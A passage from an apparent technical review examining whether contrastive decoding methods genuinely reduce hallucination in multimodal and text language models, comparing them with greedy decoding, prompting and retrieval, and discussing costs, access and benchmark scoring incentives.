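So a crude rule can produce the same gains without any information about the picture. The contrast may still carry such information, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Checking this requires looking at how the contrast changes individual answers.

### What the plausibility constraint contributes

The original comparisons used sampling, where the plausibility constraint can help by itself. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a model is asked whether a picture shows a cell phone. It gives the correct "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling gets the answer wrong 8.8% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, so the constraint discards "yes" and the answer is always right, regardless of the contrast.

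They tested the constraint alone on GQA questions, again with three models and three kinds of question. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points over ordinary sampling, while the full visual method, which includes the constraint, raised it by 2.0 points. The constraint accounts for about two thirds of the gain, less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim. The remaining third is weak evidence for the contrast, because plain greedy decoding was between 1.9 and 5.3 points more accurate than the visual method with sampling for the two LLaVA models.

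Captions give a clearer result. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO photographs. The table shows CHAIR-S scores, where lower is better. Both contrastive methods sampled and used the constraint, so the fairest baseline is sampling with the constraint but without the subtraction.

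| Decoding | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Visual contrastive | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the visual contrast to constrained sampling raised the share of captions with invented objects by about 4 to 5 percentage points on every model. Self-introspective decoding did better than constrained sampling alone on LLaVA but not on the other models. Greedy decoding scored best on every model, but Bendre and colleagues did not report recall, so greedy captions may have mentioned fewer objects.

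Both critical papers say the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding. That is accurate for yes-or-no questions on which the model is confident, but exaggerates the effect on longer text. On a scale where 1 means two answers use exactly the same tokens, LLaVA's sampled answers scored 0.34 for similarity to its greedy ones without the constraint, 0.41 with beta at 0.1 and 0.97 with beta at 1. At the usual setting of 0.1, the constraint mostly removes improbable tokens.

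The visual method does no better when both sides use greedy decoding. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it raised CHAIR-S from 21.6 to 25.4, and self-introspective decoding raised it to 24.9. (Scores from different papers are not comparable, because CHAIR depends on the prompt and on how long the captions are.)

### Does the contrast single out hallucinations?

For a yes-or-no question, the contrast adds a single number to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Bendre and colleagues examined this number on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA 1.5 7B. In the run for the visual method, the model had said "yes" correctly 3,453 times and wrongly 257 times. A contrast that detects hallucinations should push the 257 wrong answers away from "yes" and leave the correct ones alone.

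They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the contrast favours "yes" less for a randomly chosen hallucinated "yes" than for a randomly chosen correct one. Chance would give 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Average push towards "yes", hallucinated | Average push towards "yes", correct | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive | 0.523 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 96.5% |
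| Instruction contrastive | 0.639 | -0.17 | -0.06 | 25.7% |
| Self-introspective | 0.691 | 1.61 | 3.11 | 79.7% |

The visual method was indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), and it made almost every hallucinated "yes" stronger. Instruction contrastive decoding pushed in the right direction on average, but only by 0.17, which was far too little to overcome the typical "yes" lead of about 3.2.

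The test could have detected a useful contrast. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's hidden state whether the object was in the picture, and it worked well from the eighth layer on. A shift built from such a classifier's output had an AUC of about 0.89. The model therefore has the information a contrast would need, but much of it is also in the reference, and subtraction cancels what the two predictions share. The same kind of classifier still worked fairly well on the reference with the noisy picture, and nearly perfectly on the one with the misleading prompt.

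Next, they replaced the contrast with a constant, adding 0.84 to the lead of "yes" on every question. This gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for the visual method and 85.89% for self-introspective decoding. They chose 0.84 on the same questions, which slightly favours the constant. But replacing each method's pushes with that method's own average also raised accuracy, from 85.04% to 86.48% for the visual method and from 85.89% to 86.43% for self-introspective decoding. The picture could contribute only by varying the push between questions, and that variation had made both methods less accurate.

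For captions, they replaced the contrast with random noise of similar average and spread and kept the constraint. On LLaVA, replacing the visual contrast with noise lowered CHAIR-S from 57.2 to 51.4, and doing the same for self-introspective decoding lowered it from 51.8 to 51.5. The paper describes one random draw per step. If the decoder adds that number to every token's score, the probabilities don't change and the control amounts to sampling with the constraint. Either way, the visual method did worse than a control whose noise doesn't depend on the picture.

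### Making objects compete

Anything that makes a model readier to say "yes" affects its results on yes-or-no questions. Chen, Li and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark CONCOR by using multiple-choice questions. Each of 2,000 COCO photographs comes with five objects as options, only one of which is in the picture. The wrong options include an object that often appears alongside the ones shown, and one that suits the scene. For a photograph with a backpack, the options were backpack, person, dining table, zebra and sink.

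The model answered each question five times, with the options in different positions, and had to be right at least three times. The second column of the table gives the share of questions on which the real object's logit gap is larger than the wrong objects' average gap. A contrast helps the real object only if its gap is larger. The results are for LLaVA 1.5 7B, and the last two columns count questions at alpha = 1.

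| Decoding | Gaps favour the real object | Accuracy, alpha = 1 | Accuracy, alpha = 3 | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% | – | – |
| Visual contrastive | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% | 62 | 100 |
| Instruction contrastive | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% | 135 | 8 |
| Self-introspective | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 255 | 15 |

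Raising the contrast strength from 1 to 3 triples every adjustment without changing its direction. This helped the two methods that nearly always favoured the real object and hurt the other two. Self-introspective decoding corrected the most answers, but its harmful adjustments were large. On the questions it changed from right to wrong, it cut the real object's lead over the winning wrong option by an average of 2.3, compared with 0.8 for AvisC. Tripling such large adjustments overturns many more correct answers.

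Self-introspective decoding and AvisC raised accuracy on all four models tested, while the visual method lowered it on all four. Instruction contrastive decoding raised accuracy on the two LLaVA models but lowered it from 47.2% to 41.7% on InstructBLIP 7B and from 21.8% to 12.8% on InstructBLIP 13B, even though its developers reported gains for InstructBLIP on POPE.

### Why self-introspective decoding looks good in one test and not the other

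The two 2026 papers agree that the visual method doesn't work, but they disagree about self-introspective decoding. It raised accuracy by ten points on CONCOR, while Bendre and colleagues conclude that it does not reduce hallucination.

The question format explains much of this. Self-introspective decoding raised "yes" by 3.11 for objects in the picture and by 1.61 for hallucinated ones. When asked about a hallucinated object alone, the model therefore becomes more likely to wrongly say "yes". But when a real and a hallucinated object compete, only the difference matters, and the real one gains 1.5. The AUC of 0.691 and the 74.7% from CONCOR thus reflect much the same tendency. The visual method's 0.523 and 41.6% are likewise close to chance.

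Bendre and colleagues' results for captions support the same conclusion. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step, self-introspective decoding raised LLaVA's logits for real objects by 0.51 on average and lowered those for hallucinated objects by 0.19. On the two newer models it raised both, which Bendre and colleagues count as a failure because the logits for hallucinated objects rose. But those for real objects rose more on average, so hallucinated objects generally became less likely relative to real ones.

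They also dismiss the method's AUC because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in its pushes. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, so that figure would be low even for a fairly useful signal. Self-introspective decoding therefore seems to carry some information about the picture, but not enough to beat greedy decoding on any model in Bendre and colleagues' captions.

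The CONCOR results are also limited because Chen, Li and colleagues sampled every answer at a temperature of 1 and did not test greedy decoding. If a reference is so damaged that it gives all five options the same logit, subtracting it only lowers the temperature, as with the nearly flat reference for summaries. The gaps would favour the real object whenever the model already did, and sampled answers would become more accurate, but greedy answers would not change. AvisC blanks out most of the picture, so its reference may be close to this case. A lower temperature could explain its rise to 87.2% at triple strength as well as a real correction could.

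On POPE, AvisC raised correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% of the questions about present objects and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0% of those about absent objects. Chen, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that AvisC reduces hallucination, but the baseline was again sampling. When Bendre and colleagues ran the same model on 9,000 COCO questions with greedy decoding and no contrast, the corresponding figures were 76.7% and 5.7%, both better than AvisC's. The two set-ups may differ in small ways, but AvisC's gain is about what a user would get by turning off random sampling. Neither of the critical papers tested AvisC, so the method with the best results has been checked against the fewest controls.

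### How earlier words affect later objects

AvisC's lead on multiple choice also disappears when the model writes freely. On AMBER, another benchmark of image descriptions, 48.0% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucination with AvisC and 46.4% without it. Self-introspective decoding lowered the share to 39.0% and instruction contrastive decoding to 40.2%.

Chen, Li and colleagues suspect that the contrast changes other words, which then affect the objects the model mentions later. All five contrastive methods they checked made captions more descriptive, with more adjectives, numbers and spatial terms. To test whether this matters, they took 120 captions whose first sentence had no invented objects and added one of two passages. The neutral passage said that the description continued in an ordinary way. The descriptive passage called the scene bright, colourful and richly detailed but named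 no objects. The model then continued each caption without a contrast.

CHAIR-S was 20.0% after the neutral passage and 31.7% after the descriptive one, although the continuations were equally long. The share of mentioned objects that were wrong (CHAIR-I) barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%, but the descriptive passage led the model to mention 195 objects instead of 135. A contrast could also raise CHAIR-S by making the model mention more objects, even if it improved the choice between them.

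In another test, the model continued, without a contrast, from openings generated with each method. The hallucination rate was 21.3% after the model's ordinary openings, about 22.5% after those from three of the methods and 23.3% after those from AvisC. AvisC's higher rate fits its poor results on captions, but the differences are small.

### Moving the contrast into the attention layers

Some researchers accept much of this criticism and respond by changing where the contrast takes place. In *Beyond Logits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that subtracting logits also penalizes ordinary words such as "the" and "of", and that the plausibility constraint mainly repairs this damage. Their method, attention contrastive decoding, subtracts attention weights instead, which determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. For each position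 in the input, the rule is

`new weight = (1 + alpha) × original weight - alpha × noisy weight, if the noisy weight is larger`

`new weight = (1 + alpha) × original weight, otherwise`

The original weight comes from the normal input, and the noisy weight comes from the input meant to cause hallucinations. Suppose three parts of a picture have original weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and noisy weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With alpha at 1, the new weights are 1.2, 0.6 and -0.1. The model draws more on the first two parts and subtracts a small amount of the third. The weights now add to 1.7 instead of 1, so the rule can also strengthen attention overall.

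The next table gives results for LLaVA 1.5 captions. BLEU-4 measures overlap with captions that people wrote.

| Decoding | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 54.1 | 18.5 | 73.4 | 0.094 |
| Visual contrastive, no constraint | 53.4 | 17.6 | 74.9 | – |
| Visual contrastive | 51.8 | 16.2 | 76.8 | 0.054 |
| Attention contrastive | 51.0 | 14.3 | 78.3 | 0.096 |

Attention contrastive decoding uses no constraint, so the constraint cannot explain its gain. Recall rose too, so the model did not simply mention fewer objects. On the newer Qwen3-VL 8B, the method lowered CHAIR-S from 23.2 to 20.8. The ordinary visual method produced malformed output on that model, such as endless loops of foreign words, for 12.8% of POPE questions and 69.2% of MME questions, while the attention version produced none.

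But the baseline is again sampling. In Bendre and colleagues' tests, replacing sampling with greedy decoding lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-I by 3.4 points, not much less than the 4.2 points here. Attention contrastive decoding also still shifts answers towards "yes". On adversarial POPE questions, it raised the share of present objects that LLaVA confirmed from 73% to 87%, but the share of LLaVA's "yes" answers that were right fell from 83% to 75%.

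*ASCD* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with greedy decoding. The method first identifies attention heads that attend much more to text than to the image. For the main prediction, it boosts the attention scores in these heads, and for the reference, it weakens attention to the visual tokens that normally get the most. It then applies the usual contrast formula and a plausibility constraint.

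With greedy decoding on LLaVA 1.5 7B, this lowered CHAIR-S from 53.2 to 35.6, by far the largest improvement among these image methods. It also lowered CHAIR-S on four other models, including Qwen2.5-VL, where the score fell from 31.2 to 24.4. In the same tests on LLaVA, the visual method raised the score to 56.8, and instruction contrastive decoding left it almost unchanged at 52.8.

Randomness cannot explain this result. But the main table doesn't report recall, so the captions may mention fewer objects. The method also changes the main prediction as well as the reference, so the boosted attention could account for the whole gain without the subtraction. On POPE, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.5%, slightly less than Bendre and colleagues gained by adding a constant. F1 rose twice as much, from 84.1 to 86.3. These averages imply that false "yes" answers rose from roughly 6% to 11% of the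 questions about absent objects.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would keep the model, the questions and greedy decoding fixed, apply the constraint in every condition or in none, and change only the contrast. For yes-or-no questions, researchers could rank all questions by how far the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no", and measure how well the ranking separates present objects from absent ones, with and without the contrast. Adding the same constant to every difference or lowering the temperature leaves this ranking unchanged, so an improvement would have to come from information about individual pictures.

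The most useful control would take the contrast from the wrong picture. For the question about a chair, the decoder would add the logit gap computed for the same question about another photograph. This keeps the usual size and direction of the adjustment but removes its connection to the picture. If the right gaps work no better than the swapped ones, the subtraction isn't using the picture. Methods like that of Wang, Aniri and colleagues should also be compared with a version that changes the attention for the main prediction but subtracts nothing.

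Testing AvisC with greedy decoding on multiple-choice questions would show whether it changes which object ranks first or only increases the lead of the object already ranked first. For captions, researchers could compare the methods at equal recall, and also at single steps where every method continues the same text and the candidates include a real object and an invented one. Visual contrastive decoding has failed the tests of this kind that researchers have already run. The question remains open for self-introspective decoding, AvisC and the two methods that act on attention.

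## Do the gains hold on current models, and at what cost?

Many of the gains reported for contrastive decoding on images disappeared when researchers compared it with greedy decoding, a check that *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* recommends for every method of this kind. Researchers have since run similar checks on text, using models newer than the LLaMA family used in many of the original papers. Most of the newer models have open weights and 1 to 14 billion parameters. The largest in a contrastive test is Qwen3 32B, so the results may not carry over to leading commercial models.

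### Fifteen methods, mostly on one model

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested 15 methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, marked as both true and informative. TRACE-LD is a small trained network that corrects the model's logits. The methods in the last three rows change the prompt instead of the decoding.

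| Method | Questions | Greedy | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven layer settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | -1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding, alpha = 0.5 | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | -2.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | -2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| Short step-by-step reasoning | 200 | 61.0 | 75.0 | +14.0 |
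| Self-critique and revision | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |

All seven DoLa settings scored below greedy decoding. With 200 questions, one point is only two answers, so these lower scores are not evidence that DoLa does harm. But a gain of 12 to 17 points, as reported in the original DoLa paper, would have been easy to see.

TRACE-LD also did 5.8 points worse than greedy decoding on questions from HaluEval. It changed about 15% of the tokens, and more than half of these were function words, such as "the" or "of", which rarely determine whether a statement is true.

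Prompting helped much more. Short step-by-step reasoning gained 14 points with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones. Sun estimates that it took half the compute. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 75.6% to 81.2%.

These figures depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 61.1% of the greedy answers, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only 39.4% of them. Self-critique raised the score by 3.1 points with Llama as judge but lowered it by 3.9 with Astra, which was harsher on the longer revisions. The revisions also had twice the token limit of the first answers. Sun could not recover the texts of the step-by-step answers, so their large gains on TruthfulQA are based on one judge's scores.

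### Why results for DoLa differ

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ActLCD, found large gains from DoLa on some equally recent models. Their combined TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 40.8 | +12.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.1 | 41.8 | +13.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.9 | 51.8 | +13.9 |
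| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 | 44.7 | +2.3 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56.1 | 48.4 | -7.6 |

DoLa raised scores most where greedy decoding scored below 40, and lowered them where greedy decoding did best. Sun's model started at 61% and did not improve. Gemma 2 9B also appears in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of retrieval-augmented decoding, where it scored 58.3 with greedy decoding, about twice its score here, and DoLa added less than a point.

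These studies used different prompts and judges, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the pattern suggests that DoLa partly makes up for a weak set-up. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 52% of Gemma's answers were informative with greedy decoding, compared with 68% with DoLa. A prompt that encourages informative answers might produce a similar gain.

### Long answers

Short answers to trick questions are a poor guide to how a model writes long text, so Zhang and colleagues also used 120 prompts from LongFact, which call for answers often longer than a thousand tokens. GPT-4o mini split each answer into single facts and checked them.

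With greedy decoding, between 82% and 85% of the facts were correct, depending on the model. DoLa changed this share by at most 0.7 points in either direction, and SLED by at most 0.9. ActLCD raised it on all five models, by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

This share can rise slightly even when the answers contain fewer correct facts. On Llama 3.1 8B, DoLa raised the share by half a point, but the answers contained about 9% fewer correct facts. ActLCD increased both the share and the number of correct facts on this model. On GLM-4, ActLCD raised the share by 2.2 points but produced 6% fewer correct facts.

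### Invented software packages

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested methods developed by other researchers. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages for 4,000 programming tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, then checked every name against the official registries. They also corrected an error in earlier tests, which had counted modules that come with a language, such as Python's "math", as hallucinated packages. That error had inflated Python's hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

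The table gives the average percentage of recommended packages that do not exist, calculated from the paper's results for each model and language. DoLa failed badly on the two DeepSeek models, so the last column excludes those models.

| Method | All eight models | Without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Greedy | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8 | 23.7 |
| DoLa | 38.0 | 23.1 |
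| ActLCD with a simple rule | 33.8 | 25.2 |
| Nudging | 26.5 | 17.1 |
| Self-critique and revision | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| Retrieval from the registry | 18.1 | 17.3 |

No contrastive method beat greedy decoding on average, even when the DeepSeek models were excluded. Nudging, which replaces a token with another model's choice when the main model is unsure, did beat greedy decoding on the other six models. But it produced far fewer package recommendations, about 17,600 for Python compared with 47,800 for greedy decoding. When Djire and colleagues also scored whether the packages suited the task, greedy decoding scored highest.

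The test put the layer-contrast methods at a disadvantage. Every method used one fixed setting for all models. DoLa and ActLCD also ran with a penalty on repeated tokens, which greedy decoding did not have and which is poorly suited to a list that must repeat commas. ActLCD ran without the trained network that is central to the method, and instead contrasted layers whenever entropy reached 1. The greedy baseline is also doubtful. For Llama 8B and the larger DeepSeek model, the paper reports identical rates for sampling and greedy decoding in all four languages, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

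In a second test, the prompts told the models to install packages with made-up names. Mistral 7B had invented the fewest packages in the first test, but its rate of inventing them rose by an average of 48 percentage points. DoLa did worse than greedy decoding in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, while either retrieval or self-critique did best in 29. A made-up name in the prompt makes that name more probable in the output, and comparing two predictions, as DoLa does, cannot show whether the name is in a registry.

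### Answers from a supplied passage

The evidence for contrastive methods is stronger when the model has a passage to follow. Lee, Park and Lim found large gains on passages that contradict the model's memory, and reduced randomness in sampling could not explain these gains. They repeated the comparison with greedy decoding on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their factorized contrast beat every other method by 2.0 to 3.9 points when scores on conflicting and ordinary passages were averaged.

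The contrast still helps when the prompt is better. Telling the six main models to follow the passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge raised the average score on NQ-Swap from 56.9 to 60.3. Adding the factorized contrast raised it to 66.8. When a passage lacked the answer and the correct reply was "unknown", the contrast also raised the share of correct replies from 44.1% to 50.0%.

The benefit varied widely between models. On conflicting passages, the factorized contrast gained 1.7 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 10.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Context-aware decoding lost 6.2 points on ordinary passages with the same Llama model. Some of the gains for Mistral came from shorter answers, which the scoring rewards, but the factorized contrast stayed ahead when Lee, Park and Lim excluded Mistral.

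The results are less consistent when the model has to find its own passages. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (Murphy, Rizvi et al., 2025) compared a single search with an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. Two of the researchers had also worked on DeCoRe. The table gives F1 scores on 500 HotpotQA questions.

| Model and set-up | Ordinary | Context-aware | DoLa | DeCoRe |
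|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, one search | 27.0 | 21.7 | 20.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, agent | 19.5 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, one search | 39.5 | 37.8 | 39.9 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, agent | 34.7 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 29.8 |

DoLa raised Qwen's score as an agent by 13 points, but all three contrastive methods lowered the same model's score when it answered after a single search. Much of the agent's problem was formatting. With ordinary decoding, it gave a final answer in the required format on only 48% of the questions, and context-aware decoding raised this to 75%. The contrastive methods may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the agent to the format. Llama gained little from them. When the three methods were tested on three sets of questions, they lowered its score as an agent in six of the nine cases.

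### Models that reason at length

None of these comparisons tests a model while it is reasoning at length before answering. Lee, Park and Lim used Qwen3 models, which can reason this way, but switched the reasoning off.

Researchers have applied contrasts to long reasoning for other purposes. *DoubtLess* (2026) uses a contrast to shorten the reasoning. A small model makes two predictions, one when told to be brief and one when told to be verbose, and the decoder adds the difference to the large model's logits. This removed 31% of Qwen3 32B's reasoning tokens without changing its accuracy. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) contrasts predictions only at uncertain tokens, to improve reasoning with less computation. So contrasts can work on long reasoning, but it is still unknown whether they reduce unsupported claims in it.

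Contrastive decoding could help or hurt reasoning models. It could introduce an error at any of thousands of reasoning tokens, and later steps could build on that error. Reasoning may also help a model recall more facts on its own, as Sun's results on TriviaQA suggest, which would leave fewer for contrastive decoding to recover.

### Time, memory and tuning

The next table compares running costs. The times come from studies with different hardware and models, so small differences mean little.

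| Method | Predictions per token | Time (ordinary = 1) | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 2 | about 1.8 | evidence separate from the question |
| Factorized contrast | 3 | 3.1 | instruction separate from the passage |
| Induce-then-contrast decoding | 2 | about 1.6 | false examples and a trained copy |
| DoLa | 1 | 1.02 to 1.56 | access to the layers |
| ActLCD | 1 | 1.07 to 1.62 | access to the layers, labelled errors |

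DoLa needs only one pass through the model, but reading out the extra layers still takes time. Zhang and colleagues found that this added 2% to the time per token on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 56% on GLM-4.

Contrasting with a second model also takes memory. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to build the reference distribution inside a single model. Context-aware decoding needs only one set of weights, but it must store intermediate results for two prompts, which leaves less memory for other users' requests.

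Huang argues for comparing methods at equal latency where the task allows it. Someone with twice the computation available could use it for a second prediction, but also for a search, a round of reasoning or a larger model. Few of the studies make this comparison. Sun's estimates come closest, and in them reasoning clearly does better on TruthfulQA. It gained 14 points at half the compute, while DoLa took about 1.3 times as much and gained nothing.

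These methods also need tuning, and a poor setting can turn a gain into a loss. When Lee, Park and Lim doubled the contrast strength they had chosen for context-aware decoding, its loss on ordinary passages grew from 2.1 to 7.7 points. The factorized version lost only 1.2 points when they doubled both of its strengths. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) guards against this by giving every method the same tuning budget and scoring them all on separate test data.

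### Access and software

Wang, Xu and colleagues write in their survey that inference-time methods have the advantage of working with most language models. This holds for people who run the model themselves. Huang's review sorts methods by the access they require. Checking and revising a finished answer requires only a text interface, while context-aware decoding requires the logits and DoLa requires the inner layers.

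Many commercial interfaces do not expose full logits. A list of the few most probable tokens is not enough for a contrast, because the decoder cannot compute a token's logit gap if the token is on the main list but missing from the reference's list. The user would also have to choose each token and resend the text to get the next one, which would be slow and expensive.

Even with full access, old code can be a problem. DoLa's official code depends on a modified early version of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. That version does not support Llama 3, so Sun rewrote the method. Zhang and colleagues used the DoLa function that Transformers offered in 2025, but had to update the official SLED code for newer models. Different versions of the same method may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

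### When models have learned to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue that hallucination begins as ordinary statistical error in training and persists because training and benchmarks reward guessing.

The first argument concerns models that have only learned to predict text. Anyone with a model that produced only valid statements could use it to judge whether a given statement is valid, so producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

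A model could still say "I don't know", and their second argument explains why it often doesn't. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that a benchmark state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and subtract t / (1 - t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, the expected score for giving it is 0.8 - 0.2 × 9 = -1 point, so the model should decline. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

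If a model's probabilities already favour a guess, a new decoding rule doesn't fix the cause of hallucination. If the usual scores also reward guessing, they overstate the benefit of any decoder that makes a model guess more, as DoLa did with LLaMA 33B on TruthfulQA.

The same scoring can undervalue a decoder that reduces untrue answers. In Sun's test, switching from greedy to contrastive decoding cut the share of untrue answers from 34% to 7%, while the share that were both true and informative fell from 59% to 57%. Subtracting the first share from the second would give greedy decoding a score of 25 and contrastive decoding a score of 50.

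The contrast may not have caused this, however. In a separate run, which used 50 questions for most settings, 84% to 93% of answers were true whether alpha was 0.1 or 2. If the contrast were the cause, a very weak contrast should have scored close to greedy decoding's 66%. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters, since with another version the judge marked 89% of greedy answers as true. The loss of information is clearer. As alpha rose from 0.1 to 2, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%.

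Defenders of decoding methods can reply that many wrong answers concern facts the model has stored but fails to recall, as Calderon and colleagues found with GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Better scoring might teach a model to decline such questions, but a decoder that recovered the facts would let the model answer them.

That reply is sound in principle, but there is little evidence that contrastive decoding recovers such facts. Contrasting with trained references added about 4 points on TriviaQA with Llama 2, while DoLa added nothing on that benchmark with Llama 3 8B. Step-by-step reasoning, which needs no access to logits, added 5.6 points with the same Llama 3 model. Contrastive decoding with abstention also acts directly on Kalai and colleagues' diagnosis.

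In describing how they reduce hallucination, developers emphasize training and search. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to browse the web effectively and to hallucinate less when answering from memory. When developers discuss decoding, they often mean ordinary settings. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that Google used greedy decoding in its Gemini report. The documentation for Qwen3 advises against greedy decoding, so Lee, Park and Lim used sampling for their main tests. Such documents cannot rule out contrastive decoding in commercial products, since a company can apply it on its own servers without telling users.
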